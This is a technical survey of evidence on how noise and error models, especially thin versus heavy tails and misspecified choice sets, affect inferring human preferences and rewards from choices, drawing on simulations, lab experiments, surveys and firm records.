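Suppose a canteen also serves curry, but a pillar hides it from one customer. In 250 lunches she never takes it. An analyst who thinks she saw the curry every day will infer a strong aversion, just as for the vegetarian who never takes ham. No link function can correct this, because the analyst is wrong about which options she was choosing from.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies errors of this kind. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a 20-by-20 grid that contained lava and a goal. She picked the best route she had thought of, and the program assumed softmax choice from a different set of routes. The program was given the reward for the goal and had to infer how much she minded lava and how much she minded each extra step. Regret here is the reward lost compared with the same program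 given the right set of routes, so it can be negative. The table gives the averages over 24 randomly generated cases of each kind.

| Routes the program assumed she considered | Had she considered the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of hers and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of hers and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and others | No | 0.228 |
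| Some of hers and others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the error usually didn't change the program's plan. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, and the worst, at 24.7, accounts for about half of that average.

These severe errors happen when the person's choice is the worst of the routes the program considers. In one case, she had thought of only two routes, both poor, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The program compared her route with shorter, safer ones she had never considered and inferred that she liked long walks and lava, when in fact she disliked both.

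Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, so that it includes those the person considered and rejected. This makes a complete reversal less likely but doesn't remove the problem, as the example of the customer behind the pillar shows. In a similar example of theirs, a person who thinks a route has to end at the goal demonstrates a long one through lava, although a route that ended elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The program treated the safer route as one she had rejected, and its regret was 0.666.

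### Rare collisions that count for too much

The preliminary study *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to simulating a preference about rare events. Tung, Wu and colleagues simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors and doorways. They ran 50 simulations for each of seven possible movements in each scene and recorded five features, including progress towards the goal and the number of collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of movements according to the Bradley-Terry model.

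Some users valued a movement by its average reward. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, in which the weight of an outcome with probability p comes from the function

w(p) = exp(−(−log p)^γ).

When γ is below 1, rare outcomes get too much weight. With γ = 0.5, which Tung and colleagues used for their most risk-sensitive users, a 2 per cent chance of a collision counts as a 14 per cent chance. These users also gave losses three times the weight of gains.

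One learning program assumed that users valued average rewards, and the other estimated the prospect-theory parameters along with the rewards. With users who valued average rewards, the simpler program had lower regret because it had less to estimate. With prospect-theory users, the simpler program's regret stayed higher, while the other program's kept falling as the number of comparisons grew.

The simpler program can exaggerate a strong preference. If every collision in the data had a probability of 2 per cent, the program could fit the users' caution by treating a collision as about seven times as bad as it is, leaving aside their extra weight on losses. But the same users treat a 10 per cent chance as 22 per cent, only about double, so the inflated penalty would make the robot roughly three times too cautious at that risk. An analyst therefore needs comparisons at several levels of risk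 to separate how bad a collision is from how heavily people weight its probability.

Tung and colleagues measured regret against the movement that the simulated user would have chosen. A program therefore did well if it copied the user's overweighting, but this doesn't settle whether a robot should copy it. The study covers uncommon events but not very rare ones, because it relied on 50 simulations. A collision with a true probability of one in a thousand would be missing from 95 per cent of such batches, and in the rest it would appear to have a probability of at least 2 per cent. Both programs and the simulated users used the logistic curve, so the study doesn't test the tail of the choice model.

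### Cauchy noise in the labels

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, used heavy-tailed noise. A neural network assigned true rewards to four candidate answers. Wang added random noise to the rewards, used the noisy values to produce preference labels, and trained a second network on the labels. The score is the probability that the second network gives to the answer with the highest true reward, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

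The noise was either Cauchy or normal with some extra outliers. One method was a version of DPO. The other, which Wang calls anchored, measures every answer's log-probability relative to a reference network. The table gives the scores in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for labels that were probabilities rather than wins and losses.

| Noise | Method | Light | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
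| Normal with outliers | DPO | 53.1 | 49.3 | 37.5 |
| Normal with outliers | Anchored | 77.7 | 74.6 | 72.5 |
| Cauchy | DPO | 57.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Cauchy | Anchored | 74.0 | 73.5 | 72.2 |

The anchored method did much better throughout, but the gain may mostly come from having some clean data, which has nothing to do with tails. Wang first trained the method's reference network on data without noise. The version of DPO in this comparison had no reference model, although ordinary DPO uses one.

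At the severe setting, Cauchy noise did less damage than normal noise, partly because the normal noise was wider in the middle. Half of the Cauchy disturbances were smaller than 1, while half of the normal ones, excluding outliers, were smaller than 1.7. Labels also limit the damage from extreme values, because disturbances of 10 and 1,000 can both reverse a comparison and the resulting labels are nearly the same.

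The two kinds of tail differ mainly in how they affect comparisons with a large gap. At a true gap of 1, the severe Cauchy noise reverses 35 per cent of comparisons and the severe normal noise, again without outliers, reverses 39 per cent. At a gap of 10, they reverse 6 per cent and 0.2 per cent. Wang's score averages over all the gaps that occurred, so it can't show how well either method handles the large ones. Both methods also keep the softmax form, so the experiments measure how thin-tailed models cope with heavy-tailed noise, but not whether a heavy-tailed model would do better.

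### What the experimenter builds in

In the gamble and robot simulations, the program whose assumptions matched the simulated people did best, as expected. The simulations are more useful for measuring how much a mismatch worsens inference, but the size of the effect depends on the biases and environments that the experimenters choose. Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model could be worse than no inference. Hong and colleagues studied other biases, with a single unknown number to infer, and found that errors in the inferred reward stayed in proportion to errors in the model.

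Simulations also can't show how often real people choose something they strongly dislike, because the experimenter chooses the tails of the error distribution. An experimenter could simulate a vegetarian whose aversion to ham is ten times the reward gap at which people choose the better option 75 per cent of the time. She would take the ham at about one lunch in 59,000 if the errors were logistic, and at about 3 per cent of lunches if they were Cauchy.

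## Laboratory experiments with people

Laboratory experiments can measure real error rates on very easy choices, but it is harder for them to show that errors are very rare than to show that they occur. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 10, an experimenter would need about 66,000 choices without an error to be 95 per cent confident that errors are as rare as the softmax model predicts. None of the experiments below comes close to that number, so none can confirm an exponential tail. Some do show that error rates level off as the reward gap grows, or that they depend on more than reward.

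### Lapses in perception experiments

Vision researchers have measured errors on easy questions for decades. In a typical task, a faint pattern appears in one of two displays and the observer has to say which. The researchers fit a curve to the share of correct answers at each contrast. The curve rises with contrast from 50 per cent, which is guessing, towards 100 per cent, much as a link function rises with the reward gap.

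Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, show how much one lapse can distort this curve. In their example, an observer answers 50 questions at each of six contrasts. At the highest contrast she gets every question right except the last, when she blinks and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to approach 100 per cent, this one answer cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the curve can level off below 100 per cent, the slope is 1.062. The example is severe because the highest contrast is well above the others.

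Wichmann and Hill also simulated observers who answered between 120 and 960 questions and got up to 5 per cent wrong however clear the pattern was. Fitted curves that had to approach 100 per cent correct underestimated the slope by up to 30 per cent. More data made this worse, because the bias stayed the same while the confidence interval shrank around the wrong value. In reward inference, the slope corresponds to β, or to the size of every reward gap if the analyst has fixed β, so ignoring lapses causes the same kind of error as the misread sign in the queuing example.

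Wichmann and Hill report that one of them, who regularly fits such curves to real data, finds that even a single observer's error rate on the clearest patterns varies from 0 to 5 per cent between datasets. If every lapse is a guess, the lapse rate is 0 to 10 per cent, so the 10 per cent that Christiano and colleagues assumed is at the top of the range. But Wichmann and Hill warn that the individual estimates are poor, because lapses are rare and only those on easy questions are visible. They also say that an observer who makes more than 6 per cent errors on the clearest patterns should be encouraged or replaced, so their figures describe attentive people.

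Higher contrast makes a question easier but doesn't increase the loss from a mistake, so these experiments don't show whether people lapse less when more is at stake. In 1999 Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much participants could earn. Most often, higher pay had no effect on average performance, though it usually made behaviour less variable. The softmax model with a constant β predicts a much larger effect. If the reward gap is initially 1, a tenfold rise in payoffs should nearly eliminate errors.

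### When one gamble is plainly better

Economists create easy questions by pairing gambles so that one dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. For example, an even chance of £11 dominates an even chance of £10. Their expected values differ by 50 pence, the same difference as between £5.50 for sure and an even chance of £10. If reward is measured in pounds and β = 1, the softmax model predicts that people will choose the option with the lower expected value 38 per cent of the time in both cases. But hardly anyone would hesitate over the first choice, while many people would hesitate over the second.

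People are far from consistent in ordinary choices between gambles. When experimenters ask the same question twice within a short time, participants often change their answers in 15 to 30 per cent of cases. If each person has a true preference and makes independent errors, this implies an error rate of 8 to 18 per cent. Economists have explained these errors in three ways:

- David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed in 1994 that people make errors at the same rate in every choice. An error rate of 13 per cent would then apply to the £10 and £11 gambles too.
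- John Hey and Chris Orme, in the same year, added normally distributed noise to the difference in value between the gambles. Errors then become rarer as the difference grows, but they remain common when one gamble dominates another by a small amount.
- The random-preference account lets the person's attitude to risk vary from moment to moment. Since every attitude favours more money over less, she never takes the £10 gamble.

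Loomes and Sugden tested these accounts in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (1998) by having participants answer each question twice. The constant-error account generally did poorly. Additive noise predicted more choices of dominated gambles than people made, while random preferences couldn't explain the few that occurred. In 2002 Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden fitted combinations of the three to data from two groups of 46 people, who each made 100 choices. The best combination was random preferences with a small constant error rate, which fell as people gained experience.

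The softmax model has the same fault as Hey and Orme's, because it makes the error rate depend only on the gap in value. Suppose people take the £10 gamble 1 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the inferred gap between the gambles is 4.6, so an analyst would conclude that the extra pound is worth £9.20 to them. A low error rate can occur because people care a great deal about the difference or only because the comparison is easy, but the softmax model treats either case as a strong preference.

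Dominance can also be hard to see. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, report that most people choose the first of these gambles, although the second dominates it:

| Gamble | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $91 | 92% chance of $99 |
| Second | 2% chance of $6 | 3% chance of $8 | 95% chance of $99 |

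The second gamble dominates the first, as can be seen by building both from a 5 per cent chance of $6 and a 95 per cent chance of $99. The first gamble lowers part of the $99 chance to $91, and the second raises part of the $6 chance to $8. The first looks better because two of its three prizes are large. Most choices here are errors, so no amount of symmetric noise around the true values can explain them. A softmax fit with a separate reward for each prize could assign a higher reward to $91 than to $99.

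### Cautious people who seem to gamble

The softmax model can even get the order of two people's attitudes to risk wrong. Economists often describe a person's aversion to risk by a number ω, which determines the reward of m dollars:

u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1 − ω), or log m if ω = 1.

At ω = 0, every dollar is worth the same. As ω rises, large prizes add less reward, so risky gambles become less attractive. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) shows that when such rewards are used in standard random utility models, the predicted probability of taking the riskier gamble can still rise with ω.

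In the working-paper version, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) use a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. If ω = 1, the gamble's expected reward is 0.1 × log 60, or 0.41, and the reward of the sure $5 is log 5, or 1.61. With β = 1, this gap of 1.2 gives a 23 per cent probability of gambling. If ω = 2, the reward of m dollars is −1/m, so the gamble is worth −0.90 and the sure $5 is worth −0.20. The gap shrinks to 0.7, and the probability of gambling rises to 33 per cent.

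The table extends the example. Its second column gives the sure amount the person would value as much as the gamble. The last column uses the softmax model again, with β = 1, but uses that sure amount, in dollars, as the gamble's reward.

| ω | Sure amount equal to the gamble | Chance of gambling, reward u(m) | Chance of gambling, reward in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% | 87% |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | 25% | 10% |
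| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% | 4.4% |
| 1 | $1.51 | 23% | 2.9% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% | 2.0% |
| 10 | $1.01 | 48% | 1.8% |

The third column rises again because a higher ω also shrinks the differences between rewards. At ω = 10, the rewards of $5 and $60 are almost identical, and the reward of $1 is only 0.11 lower, so a softmax chooser with β = 1 picks almost at random. The model predicts that she will take the gamble over $5 nearly half the time, even though she values it at barely more than a sure dollar.

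An analyst who fits this model can't tell some very different people apart. A person who gambles 33 per cent of the time could have an ω of 2 or of about 0.32. Someone who always refuses the gamble gets an estimate of 0.75, however many times she is offered it, because no other ω makes gambling less likely. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that with this reward formula, the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates. It arises whatever the distribution of the noise, as long as the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution for both gambles, so replacing the logistic curve with a heavy-tailed one wouldn't help.

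They then reanalysed an experiment with 253 people. The standard model gave an average ω of 0.66, while a model that puts the noise in ω itself gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, respectively. The same problem can in principle occur when estimating how people discount the future, but there the two models gave almost the same results (0.27 and 0.26).

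One version of the random-preference account puts the noise in ω. The person takes the gamble whenever her momentary ω is below 0.19, where she is indifferent, so a higher typical ω always makes gambling less likely. But this model gives dominated gambles a probability of zero, so an analyst would have to add lapses to explain the few people who take them.

The economists Conte and Hey (2026) argue in *REDRUM* that criticism of the standard model goes too far, because the problem arises only under restrictive assumptions about the noise. If the analyst estimates β together with ω, a change in β can compensate for a change in the overall scale of rewards. Estimates can still go wrong if different sets of gambles have different scales and the analyst uses one β for all of them. In their simulations, allowing the noise to vary between sets restored stable estimates. For the person who always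 refuses the gamble, however, a free β only removes the limit of 0.75. If β is large enough, any ω above 0.19 explains her refusals, so the analyst needs data on her other choices to estimate ω.

*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) objects that critics have demanded a steady fall in probability even for some choices where it isn't clearly warranted. It proposes random utility models that satisfy a weaker condition, and shows that some models already in use satisfy it too. One of these adds noise to a gamble's equivalent sure amount, as in the last column of the table, but uses a different formula for risk aversion. Both columns of probabilities describe the same person with the same softmax formula, so the large difference between them comes entirely from the unit in which the analyst measures reward.

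### Rare outcomes, described and experienced

Real people, like those simulated with cumulative prospect theory, tend to overweight small stated probabilities. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who proposed the theory, estimated the weights from 25 graduate students' choices between gambles. For the median student, a 1 per cent chance of a gain counted as about 5.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of a loss as about 4 per cent. An analyst who ignored this overweighting would overestimate how bad the loss was by a factor of about four.

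Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of Tversky and Kahneman's theory to experimental data, each with a different combination of formulas for the value of money, the weighting of probabilities and the noise. The best version combined a logistic curve for the noise with Drazen Prelec's formula for weighting probabilities. Tung and colleagues also drew on Prelec's work for their simulated users. The logistic curve can thus work well for ordinary choices between gambles once the model allows for distorted probabilities, although an overall fit like this gives little information about rare errors.

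When people learn the odds from experience, the distortion often seems to go the other way. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 50 students written descriptions of gambles. Another 50 students saw only two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one real choice. Each question had 25 answers per group. The table gives the results for the three questions with a 32-point outcome, and the reward a softmax fit would infer for that outcome, assuming β = 1 per point and correct values for everything else.

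| Risky option | Alternative | Took the risk: described | Took the risk: experienced | Inferred reward: described | Inferred reward: experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% | 29 | 16 |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% | 53 | −50 |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% | −36 | −21 |

In the second row, the softmax fit gives 32 points an inferred value of 53 for students who read the odds and a negative value for those who sampled them. The errors are largest in this row because the analyst divides by a probability of 2.5 per cent, which magnifies any mistake about how people weighted that probability.

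Small samples explain much of the difference. The median student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or about seven times per button. In seven draws, an outcome with a 10 per cent chance fails to appear 48 per cent of the time, and one with a 2.5 per cent chance fails to appear 84 per cent of the time. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the students' choices fitted ordinary prospect theory once the analysis used the frequencies they had seen. On this view, the students misjudged the odds but had no unusual attitude to rare events.

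Later studies disagree about what remains after correcting for sampling error. In 2009 Christoph Ungemach and colleagues had participants see samples that matched the true probabilities, and found that they still gave rare outcomes too little weight. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner and colleagues controlled for sampling in two reanalyses and three new experiments, and found the reverse. People overweighted small probabilities more when they learned them from experience than when they read them. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, found a robust gap between described and experienced gambles. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap persisted when sampling error was almost absent. Its size also depended on whether one of the options was safe.

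Demonstrations usually come from experienced people. A driver who has crossed a bridge a hundred times without trouble may think it perfectly safe, even though it collapses once in a thousand crossings. An analyst who knows the true odds, and assumes the driver does, will infer that she hardly minds a collapse. If she had read the odds in the newspaper, the analyst might instead overestimate her fear of a collapse. So the analyst has to know how a person learned about a rare event before inferring how much she cares about it.

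### Similar routes

Robotics researchers have also tested whether people's choices depend only on reward. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, recruited 80 people online to choose routes around an obstacle on a grid, and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left route and a right route of equal length (a third, worse route tested attention), and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had the same options plus two more routes on the right, of the same length and shape. The softmax model predicts that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, but 41 per cent went left.

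This is the same problem as the second pot of soup. An analyst who applied the softmax model to the second group would infer that people prefer the left route by about 0.7, although the first group showed almost no preference. Bobu and colleagues' alternative, LESS, divides the exponential of each route's reward by a measure of how many similar routes there are. It predicted 47.5 per cent, and the observed result was not significantly different.

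The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the second group had only 37 people, who each made one choice. The reported significance test also treats the 47.5 per cent as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value for the softmax prediction from about 0.01 to about 0.08. All the main routes were equally good, so the experiment doesn't test how fast errors fall as rewards diverge.

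The density of similar options also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. If many of the available routes resemble the one shown, the softmax model learns too little from it, because the many good alternatives make that exact route improbable. If few do, it learns too much, so a preference revealed by an unusual route can look stronger than it is. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, with instructions such as keeping it away from a laptop. Exact inference was impossible, so they compared each demonstration with ten random sets of alternative routes. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results than the softmax model when each set had 100 routes or fewer, and there was no difference with 300 or more. The participants' true rewards were unknown, so this doesn't show which results were more accurate.

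### Errors that repeat

The standard softmax model also treats a person's errors in successive actions as independent. Suppose a cook always takes the longer of two ways round a kitchen counter because she doesn't know the shorter one. If the longer way gives her 1 less reward than the shorter one and β = 1, the model gives it a probability of 27 per cent on every trip, even after she has taken it nine times in a row. An analyst who used those nine trips to infer her rewards would conclude that she likes the longer way.

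*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) moves the randomness from single actions to whole policies. Policies with higher total reward are exponentially more probable, but each person keeps acting on the same policy. If the cook's only possible policies are always taking the shorter way and always taking the longer one, a single trip is enough to identify hers. In general, the program starts with a distribution over many policies and updates it as it observes her actions.

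Laidlaw and Dragan tested a model of systematic human error on Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver food together. The model predicted human play and worked with human partners as well as models trained to imitate people did, while using far less human data. This is good evidence that people's errors are systematic. But the model was given the game's reward function, so the test measured how well it predicted play, not how well it inferred what people want. The probability of a policy is also still exponential in its reward, so a habit that loses a lot of reward remains almost impossible under the model.

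### What people compare when they judge a clip

The usual model of how people compare two short clips of behaviour assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead judge how good the decisions were, as measured by regret. A clip's regret is the amount by which its rewards, plus the value of the state where it ends, fall short of the best achievable from its starting state.

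Suppose a delivery van pays $1 for every square it crosses. One clip shows it moving two squares towards its destination, and another shows it moving two squares away from the same starting point. The van pays $2 in both clips, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. But the van ends the second clip four squares further from its destination than it ends the first, so the second clip has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that 98 per cent of people will prefer the first clip (with β = 1).

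Knox and colleagues taught participants a game of this kind, with $50 for reaching the destination and a $50 penalty for hitting a sheep. After exclusions, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average log loss on held-out comparisons was 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, against 0.69 for always predicting an even split. The regret model's advantage is modest, since these losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of 57 per cent rather than 54. However, participants could also answer that two clips were equally good, which limits how well any model can do.

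The summed-reward model failed more seriously at learning rewards. Adding $2 to the reward for every square doesn't change the model's predictions for clips of equal length, but it turns a cost of $1 per square into a gain of $1, and a van that gains $1 per square earns the most by never arriving. Knox and colleagues collected a second set of comparisons solely to help this model, because the policy it learned from the first set alone was worse than driving at random.

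Both models use the logistic curve, but the data are poorly suited to testing its tail. Knox and colleagues excluded anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which they took as a sign of inattention or misunderstanding. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed some of the errors that would show how often people violate a strong preference. The attention check in the route experiment and the advice to replace careless observers in vision research have a similar effect. Error rates measured on easy questions may therefore be too low for unscreened people.

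In later work, the same group studied what happens when people judge by regret but the analyst assumes they judge by summed reward. They found that the program learns an estimate of how good each action is given all its later consequences, and that using this estimate as a reward function for planning does little harm if one specific pitfall is avoided. But the estimate depends on the environment, so it may be wrong in a different one. In 2025 Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model. They showed participants the quantities in a chosen preference model, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question, and each method brought the answers closer to that model.

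## Surveys and records of real decisions

Laboratory experiments rarely put much at stake, so they test strong preferences only weakly. Surveys offer another source of evidence, which economists often use to value things that nobody sells, such as a clean coast or the survival of a species. In a contingent valuation survey, each respondent reads about a programme and answers whether she would pay one stated price for it, often as a tax. The researchers assign the prices at random, so they can plot the share of yes answers against the price. The curve should fall as the price rises.

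The area under this curve is the mean willingness to pay. A respondent who would pay up to £30 says yes at every price from zero to £30, so she contributes a strip of length 30, and averaging the strips over all respondents gives

mean = ∫ P(yes at price t) dt, for t from zero to infinity.

The curve resembles a link function with the reward gap measured in money. But each person answers only once, so the curve combines differences between people with randomness in each person's answers. If 10 per cent say yes at £100, a tenth of the population may value the programme at more than £100, or everyone may have a one-in-ten chance of saying yes.

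### Beyond the highest price

Suppose £100 is the highest price in the survey and 10 per cent of respondents accept it. Mean willingness to pay also depends on how many would have accepted higher prices, which the survey did not measure. If the share accepting a price of t pounds falls exponentially from 100 per cent at zero, it equals exp(−t/43.4), and prices above £100 add about £4 to the mean. If the share instead follows a power law above £100, 0.1 × (t/100)^(−a), those prices add 10/(a − 1) pounds when a is above 1, and the mean is infinite when a is 1 or less.

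| Tail beyond £100 | Added to the mean | Yes share at £200 | Yes share at £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | £4 | 1% | one in ten billion |
| Power law, exponent 1.5 | £20 | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Power law, exponent 1.1 | £100 | 4.7% | 0.8% |
| Power law, exponent 1 | infinite | 5% | 1% |

All four curves agree with the answer at £100. A few hundred answers at £200 would usually be enough to distinguish the exponential curve from the others. It would take more than 2,000 to distinguish an exponent of 1.5 from one of 1.1, and the means of those two curves differ by £80.

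Analysts can choose a tail without noticing. A logistic curve in the price has a thin tail, and because it extends to negative prices, it can even give a negative mean. A logistic curve in the logarithm of the price is

1 / (1 + (t/m)^a),

where m is the median. Its tail is a power law, so the mean is infinite if the estimate of a is 1 or less. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat Tails and Truncated Bids in Contingent Valuation*, cite a case from a 2002 book by Haab and McConnell in which the same answers gave a mean below zero or above $1,000, depending on the formula.

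### A shorebird survey with very high prices

Parsons and Myers tried to find the price at which almost everyone says no. They surveyed 1,382 people in New Jersey and Delaware, asking them to vote for or against a programme to protect the red knot, a declining shorebird that stops at Delaware Bay on its migration north. The programme would cost each household a one-time tax, and each person saw one of twelve amounts between $25 and $10,000.

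To avoid extrapolating, they used a lower-bound estimator. This counts someone who would accept $200 but not $300 as valuing the programme at exactly $200, and someone who would accept the highest price as valuing it at exactly that price. The estimate is the sum, over all the prices, of

(price − next lower price) × (yes share at that price).

For example, if 30 per cent of respondents say yes at £50 and 10 per cent say yes at £100, it gives 50 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.1, or £20. The table gives Parsons and Myers' estimates of the mean if the survey had stopped at each price.

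| Highest price | Yes share at that price | Lower-bound mean |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 41% | $102 |
| $500 | 35% | $204 |
| $1,000 | 25% | $327 |
| $2,000 | 21% | $533 |
| $3,000 | 38% | $897 |
| $5,000 | 16% | $1,220 |
| $10,000 | 23% | $2,254 |

The share of respondents who said yes never came close to zero. A power law through the points for $200 and $10,000 has an exponent of about 0.15, so extrapolating from it gives an infinite mean willingness to pay. It also implies that one person in a thousand would pay about 10²⁰ dollars to protect the red knot, which is impossible.

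The lower-bound estimator always gives a finite mean, but here that mean depends mostly on the highest price. Raising that price from $200 to $10,000 multiplied the mean by 22. The increase from $5,000 to $10,000 alone added more than $1,000 to the mean, and this depended on about 30 people who said yes to the largest tax. The median was $89 whatever the highest price, because it depends only on where the curve crosses 50 per cent. But a government comparing total benefits with total costs needs the mean.

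Parsons and Myers do not believe their own estimates. If the highest one were right, the programme would be worth over $15 billion to the two states, or $400,000 to $900,000 for each additional bird, although only 12 per cent of the respondents had already heard of the species. The average household gives about $4 to wildlife conservation. They attribute the fat tail to hypothetical bias, the tendency of people to misstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it.

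They tried two corrections. One gave less weight to respondents who were unsure of their vote, which lowered the yes share at $10,000 from 23 to 15 per cent. They report that the mean fell to $1,030, but this is probably a misprint. By their formula, a yes share of 15 per cent adds $750 over the last $5,000, and their corrected mean up to that point was already $993, so the total should be about $1,740. The other correction replaced the stated tax with the tax people expected to pay, which reduced the mean to $1,508. A third of those who saw the $10,000 tax expected to pay less.

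Some respondents may say yes at any price to show support for the cause, and the lower-bound estimator values each of them at $10,000. If they make up a tenth of the sample, the mean for everyone else is about $1,390, and if they make up a fifth, it is about $320. The lapse rate poses the same difficulty. The survey therefore shows that unexpected answers can remain common at very high stakes, but it doesn't show that many people care enormously about the red knot.

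Fat tails are common in such surveys. Parsons and Myers collected 86 studies published between 1990 and 2015. In about 60 per cent of them, at least a fifth of respondents accepted the highest price in one or more of the scenarios. In a survey about migratory birds, Desvousges and colleagues found in 1993 that dropping the highest price, $1,000, cut the mean to 48 per cent of its original value in one case and 34 per cent in another.

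### More precise answers and better questions

The lower bound, at least, is easy to estimate without a correct link function. Negi and Wooldridge (2020), in *Robust and Efficient Estimation of Potential Outcome Means Under Random Assignment*, apply their method to a survey that asked Californians whether they would pay one of five randomly assigned prices for a programme to prevent oil spills. The bound is a weighted sum of the shares who said yes at each price, so they make it more precise by adjusting those shares for differences in respondents' characteristics. The most precise version uses a logistic curve for this adjustment. Its estimate converges to the right value even if the curve is wrong, because the prices were random and the method only has to estimate answers to questions that people were asked. The bound does not measure what anyone would pay above the highest price.

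Yes-or-no answers also don't separate the differences between people from the uncertainty in each person's answer. Méango and Girsberger (2025), in *Just Ask Them Twice*, separate the two by asking people for the percentage chance that they would choose each option. They prove that two such answers per person are enough to identify how willingness to pay varies across a population, without assuming a particular noise distribution, as long as the survey assigns the options' features at random. Some earlier surveys of this kind asked each person more than 20 questions, and one asked up to 42.

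Their application compares public-sector and private-sector jobs, using a survey of students at two highly selective universities in Côte d'Ivoire. At equal wages, the top tenth of students valued one sector over the other by at least 60 per cent of the average public-sector wage they expected. The bottom tenth had the opposite preference, worth at least 69 per cent of that wage. A single reward function fitted to all the students would not capture either group's preferences. However, the students' answers were hypothetical too.

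### Reading the tail from unexpected decisions

Records of real decisions avoid hypothetical bias, but the analyst can't choose what was at stake. In *A Simple and Powerful Diagnostic Test for Binary Choice Models*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) test for thin tails in such records without fitting a choice model. They consider a yes-or-no decision where "yes" becomes more likely as an observed quantity X grows. For example, X could be a firm's size and the decision could be whether to apply for a patent. In the simplest version, the firm applies if X is at least as large as a noise term ε. If a very large firm doesn't apply, ε must have been larger than the firm's size, so the sizes of the largest firms that didn't apply show how large the noise can get.

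Let f(x) be the density of X among all firms and q(x) the probability that a firm of size x says no. By Bayes' rule, the density of X among the firms that say no is proportional to f(x)·q(x). If f and q both have power-law tails, so does their product, and the exponents of the two tails add up. Ji and colleagues work with the reciprocals of these exponents, which they call indices. If X has index λ and q has index ξ, the index of X among the firms that say no is

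γ = λξ / (λ + ξ).

If q falls faster than any power, as it does with normal or logistic noise, then γ = 0. An analyst can therefore test whether the tail is thin by checking whether γ is zero, using only observed firm sizes.

The example of the canteen customer who overlooks vouchers shows why this works. Suppose that on 10,000 days one of two identical trays carries a voucher, which is worth more than £x with probability 1/x for any x above 1. About 1,000 of the vouchers will be worth more than £10. If she takes the other tray with probability 1/(2 + x) when the voucher is worth £x, she will miss about 44 of these 1,000. If instead her noise is logistic with β = 1 and a voucher's reward is its value in pounds, she will almost certainly miss none of them.

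The test takes the k largest values of X among the "no" answers, subtracts the smallest of the k from each, and divides by their range, so the units don't matter. Under a thin tail, the average gap between the largest and second-largest values is twice the average gap between the second and third, and three times that between the third and fourth. Under a heavy tail, the gaps at the top are wider still. The test compares the probability of the observed spacing at γ = 0 with its average probability over values of γ between 0 and 1.

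Its assumptions allow the noise to depend on X and to vary in spread, and they don't require the reward to be linear in X. But X must have a power-law tail, because a thin-tailed X would rarely be large enough to be informative. Both answers must occur, and q must follow one of a few regular patterns at large values of X. A rejection is evidence of heavy-tailed noise only if, in addition, other influences on the decision don't have heavy tails and X still affects the decision at the top of its range. For example, if a fixed share of firms never applied for patents, q would level off, as it does with lapses, and X would have the same tail among firms that answered no as among all firms.

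In simulations with 1,000 observations and k = 50, the test wrongly rejected logistic noise in 3 per cent of runs and correctly rejected Cauchy noise in 51 per cent. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence for a thin tail. A rejection is evidence about the tail only within the range of the data. Ji and colleagues constructed distributions that follow a power law up to a high threshold and become exponential beyond it. The test rejected these more than 60 per cent of the time, although they are thin-tailed.

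### Large firms without patents

Ji and colleagues applied the test to Chinese firms in 2014 and 2015, combining a national tax survey with patent records. A firm's answer was yes if it applied for at least one patent that year, and X was its value added in the previous year. With k set to 50, 70 or 100, the test rejected a thin tail in both years with p-values below 0.01. With k = 25, the p-value was below 0.01 for 2015 but 0.17 for 2014. They suggest that rare but large shocks, such as a technological opportunity or a change in credit conditions, influence the decision to innovate.

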